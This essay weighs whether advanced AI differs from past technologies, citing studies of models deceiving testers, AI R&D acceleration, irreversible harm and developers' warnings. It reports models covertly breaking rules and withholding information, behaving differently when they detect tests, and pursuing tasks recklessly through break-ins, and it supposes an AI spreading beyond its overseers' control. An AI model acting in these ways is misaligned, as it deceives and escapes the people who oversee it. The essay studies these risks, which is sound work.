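There is some evidence that AI systems deceive people. Prospect quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that developers are catching their systems in lies that nobody trained them to tell. Experiments provide better evidence. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had acted covertly in about 13 per cent of tests designed to elicit such behaviour, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. After training against this behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent.

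The fall supports the defenders because it suggests that ordinary engineering can reduce the problem. However, the trained models also detected tests more often, which may explain part of the improvement. If so, they had become slightly more like Volkswagen's cars, which lowered their emissions when their software detected a test.

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are mixed evidence, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly but did not try to hide what they were doing. The break-ins also fit poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the harm happened during testing rather than after customers had adopted a product.

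### Speed of change and speed of correction

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

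Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but scores were rising only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

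*But AI is Different* cites current systems' lack of any self-improvement as a reason for doubt. METR's estimate weakens both that example and the claim that no observation can be relevant to the dispute.

American regulators took about four years to act on the 1975 findings about small leaks in reactors, and did so only after an accident. If people took as long to act on a warning about AI, Anthropic would in that time make progress that would have taken eight years at its earlier pace. Using METR's range, the figure would be between about 5 and 12 years.

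Companies may also notice their own warning signs late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Defenders can reply that METR measured tasks with clear answers. Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research tasks, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones is growing.

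Faster progress in the laboratory also need not mean faster change outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, objects in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users. In a study the reply cites, 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to arrange it.

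The group expects AI companies to be among the most important early users of AI, which face few of the obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital. This seems to be the central disagreement about speed. A hospital's caution protects its patients from a bad tool, but not anyone from a system that becomes dangerous inside the company that made it.

People can correct some mistakes in software much faster than they could in the older cases. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and withdrew it days later. But OpenAI could act quickly because the fault was easy to see and the model ran on computers the company controlled.

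### Harms that cannot be undone

Past technologies have also caused irreversible harm. Lead, for example, permanently lowered children's IQs. But the critics claim that advanced AI could do harm that leaves nobody able to learn from the mistake. Swoboda and colleagues write that if superintelligence threatens human survival, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. A large nuclear war would be similar, which is why governments have tried to prevent the first one instead of improving their methods after each.

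Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many overlapping defences, so no single failure is fatal. They also warn that drastic measures could do great harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For instance, confining powerful models to a few approved companies would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' security. Such a restriction could also be hard to reverse.

So far people have contained the known failures of AI systems. This is only mildly reassuring because hardly any of those systems could have caused a catastrophe, and the clean record of earlier technologies has the same weakness. A better reason for concern is that developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If someone used such a model to make a dangerous pathogen, the harm could be permanent even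 if the model had no goals of its own.

Luci, the agent that replied to *But AI is Different*, argued that wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when the bad outcomes are much worse than the good ones are good. That seems right, but a government can't decide from this argument alone how much to give up for safety, because that depends on probabilities that the two sides dispute.

### Developers who warn of danger

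The makers of leaded petrol and CFCs mostly reassured the public, whereas AI companies have increasingly warned it about the risks of their technology. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and that companies should slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). This partly answers Swoboda and colleagues, who had doubted that competitors would cooperate, though endorsing a slower pace is much easier than adopting one.

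Amodei (2026) proposed in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that legislation should cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower overall pace. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

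A 90-day wait is short by the standards of the older cases. It would give testers time to find faults that appear quickly, but not harms like those of leaded petrol, which took researchers decades to measure.

Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, rather than being fixed. If he is right, a base rate from past technologies is informative only if people take about as much care with AI as they did with those technologies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

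David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks had told the companies in September to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wanted them to be legally liable for harm done by their products and did not want a system of government approval.

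People who favour regulation share some of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules, but not ones designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charge is plausible, because the leading company gains if new rules hold back its rivals. But companies can profit from both real and exaggerated dangers, so a commercial motive is poor evidence of whether a danger is real. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits. Critics suspected it of wanting a market for its substitutes, but the damage to the ozone layer was real. Y2K consultants profited from a danger that was largely exaggerated.

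Defenders can also point to how often people have raised alarms about AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, estimates that safety fears have taken over public discussion of AI about once a year since 2023. Even Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks some of the least sensible voices dominated in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

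Outsiders can't fully check the companies' present warnings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic therefore controls much of the evidence for its warning, and it has a commercial interest in how people respond.

### Observations that would move each side

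Narayanan and Kapoor say that a single breakthrough should not count against their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. But they also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and both predictions can be checked.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay from May 2026, argues that both predictions have failed or soon will. The experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters weaken the second prediction but don't refute it, because changing one's mind about a policy or giving to charity is not clearly against one's own interests.

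In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected a loop of AI self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years. If AI is doing most AI research by 2035 and progress has not accelerated sharply, the group will have been wrong about its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything a person can. Narayanan and Kapoor would not agree, because they think laws and institutions can limit the power of even a very capable system. Evidence about ability alone therefore won't settle the argument.

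Other evidence would also be relevant to the four proposed differences. Most of the evidence that should worry the defenders would come after some harm had begun, and the evidence that should reassure the critics would take years to collect.

| Proposed difference | Defenders should worry more if | Critics should worry less if |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and hidden failures | Models in ordinary use conceal serious failures from the people running them | Researchers develop a reliable test for concealment and find less of it in each more capable model |
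| Speed | Experts accept agents' open-ended research, and progress accelerates at several companies | AI does more of the research but progress returns to its earlier pace |
| Harm that cannot be undone | An AI system spreads to outside computers and people cannot remove it | People repeatedly contain serious accidents and misuse, including misuse of downloaded models |
| Developers' warnings | Companies hold back finished models at great cost to themselves, or independent evaluators publish evidence that supports the warnings | Evaluators with full access, and no stake in the result, find that the companies overstated the danger |
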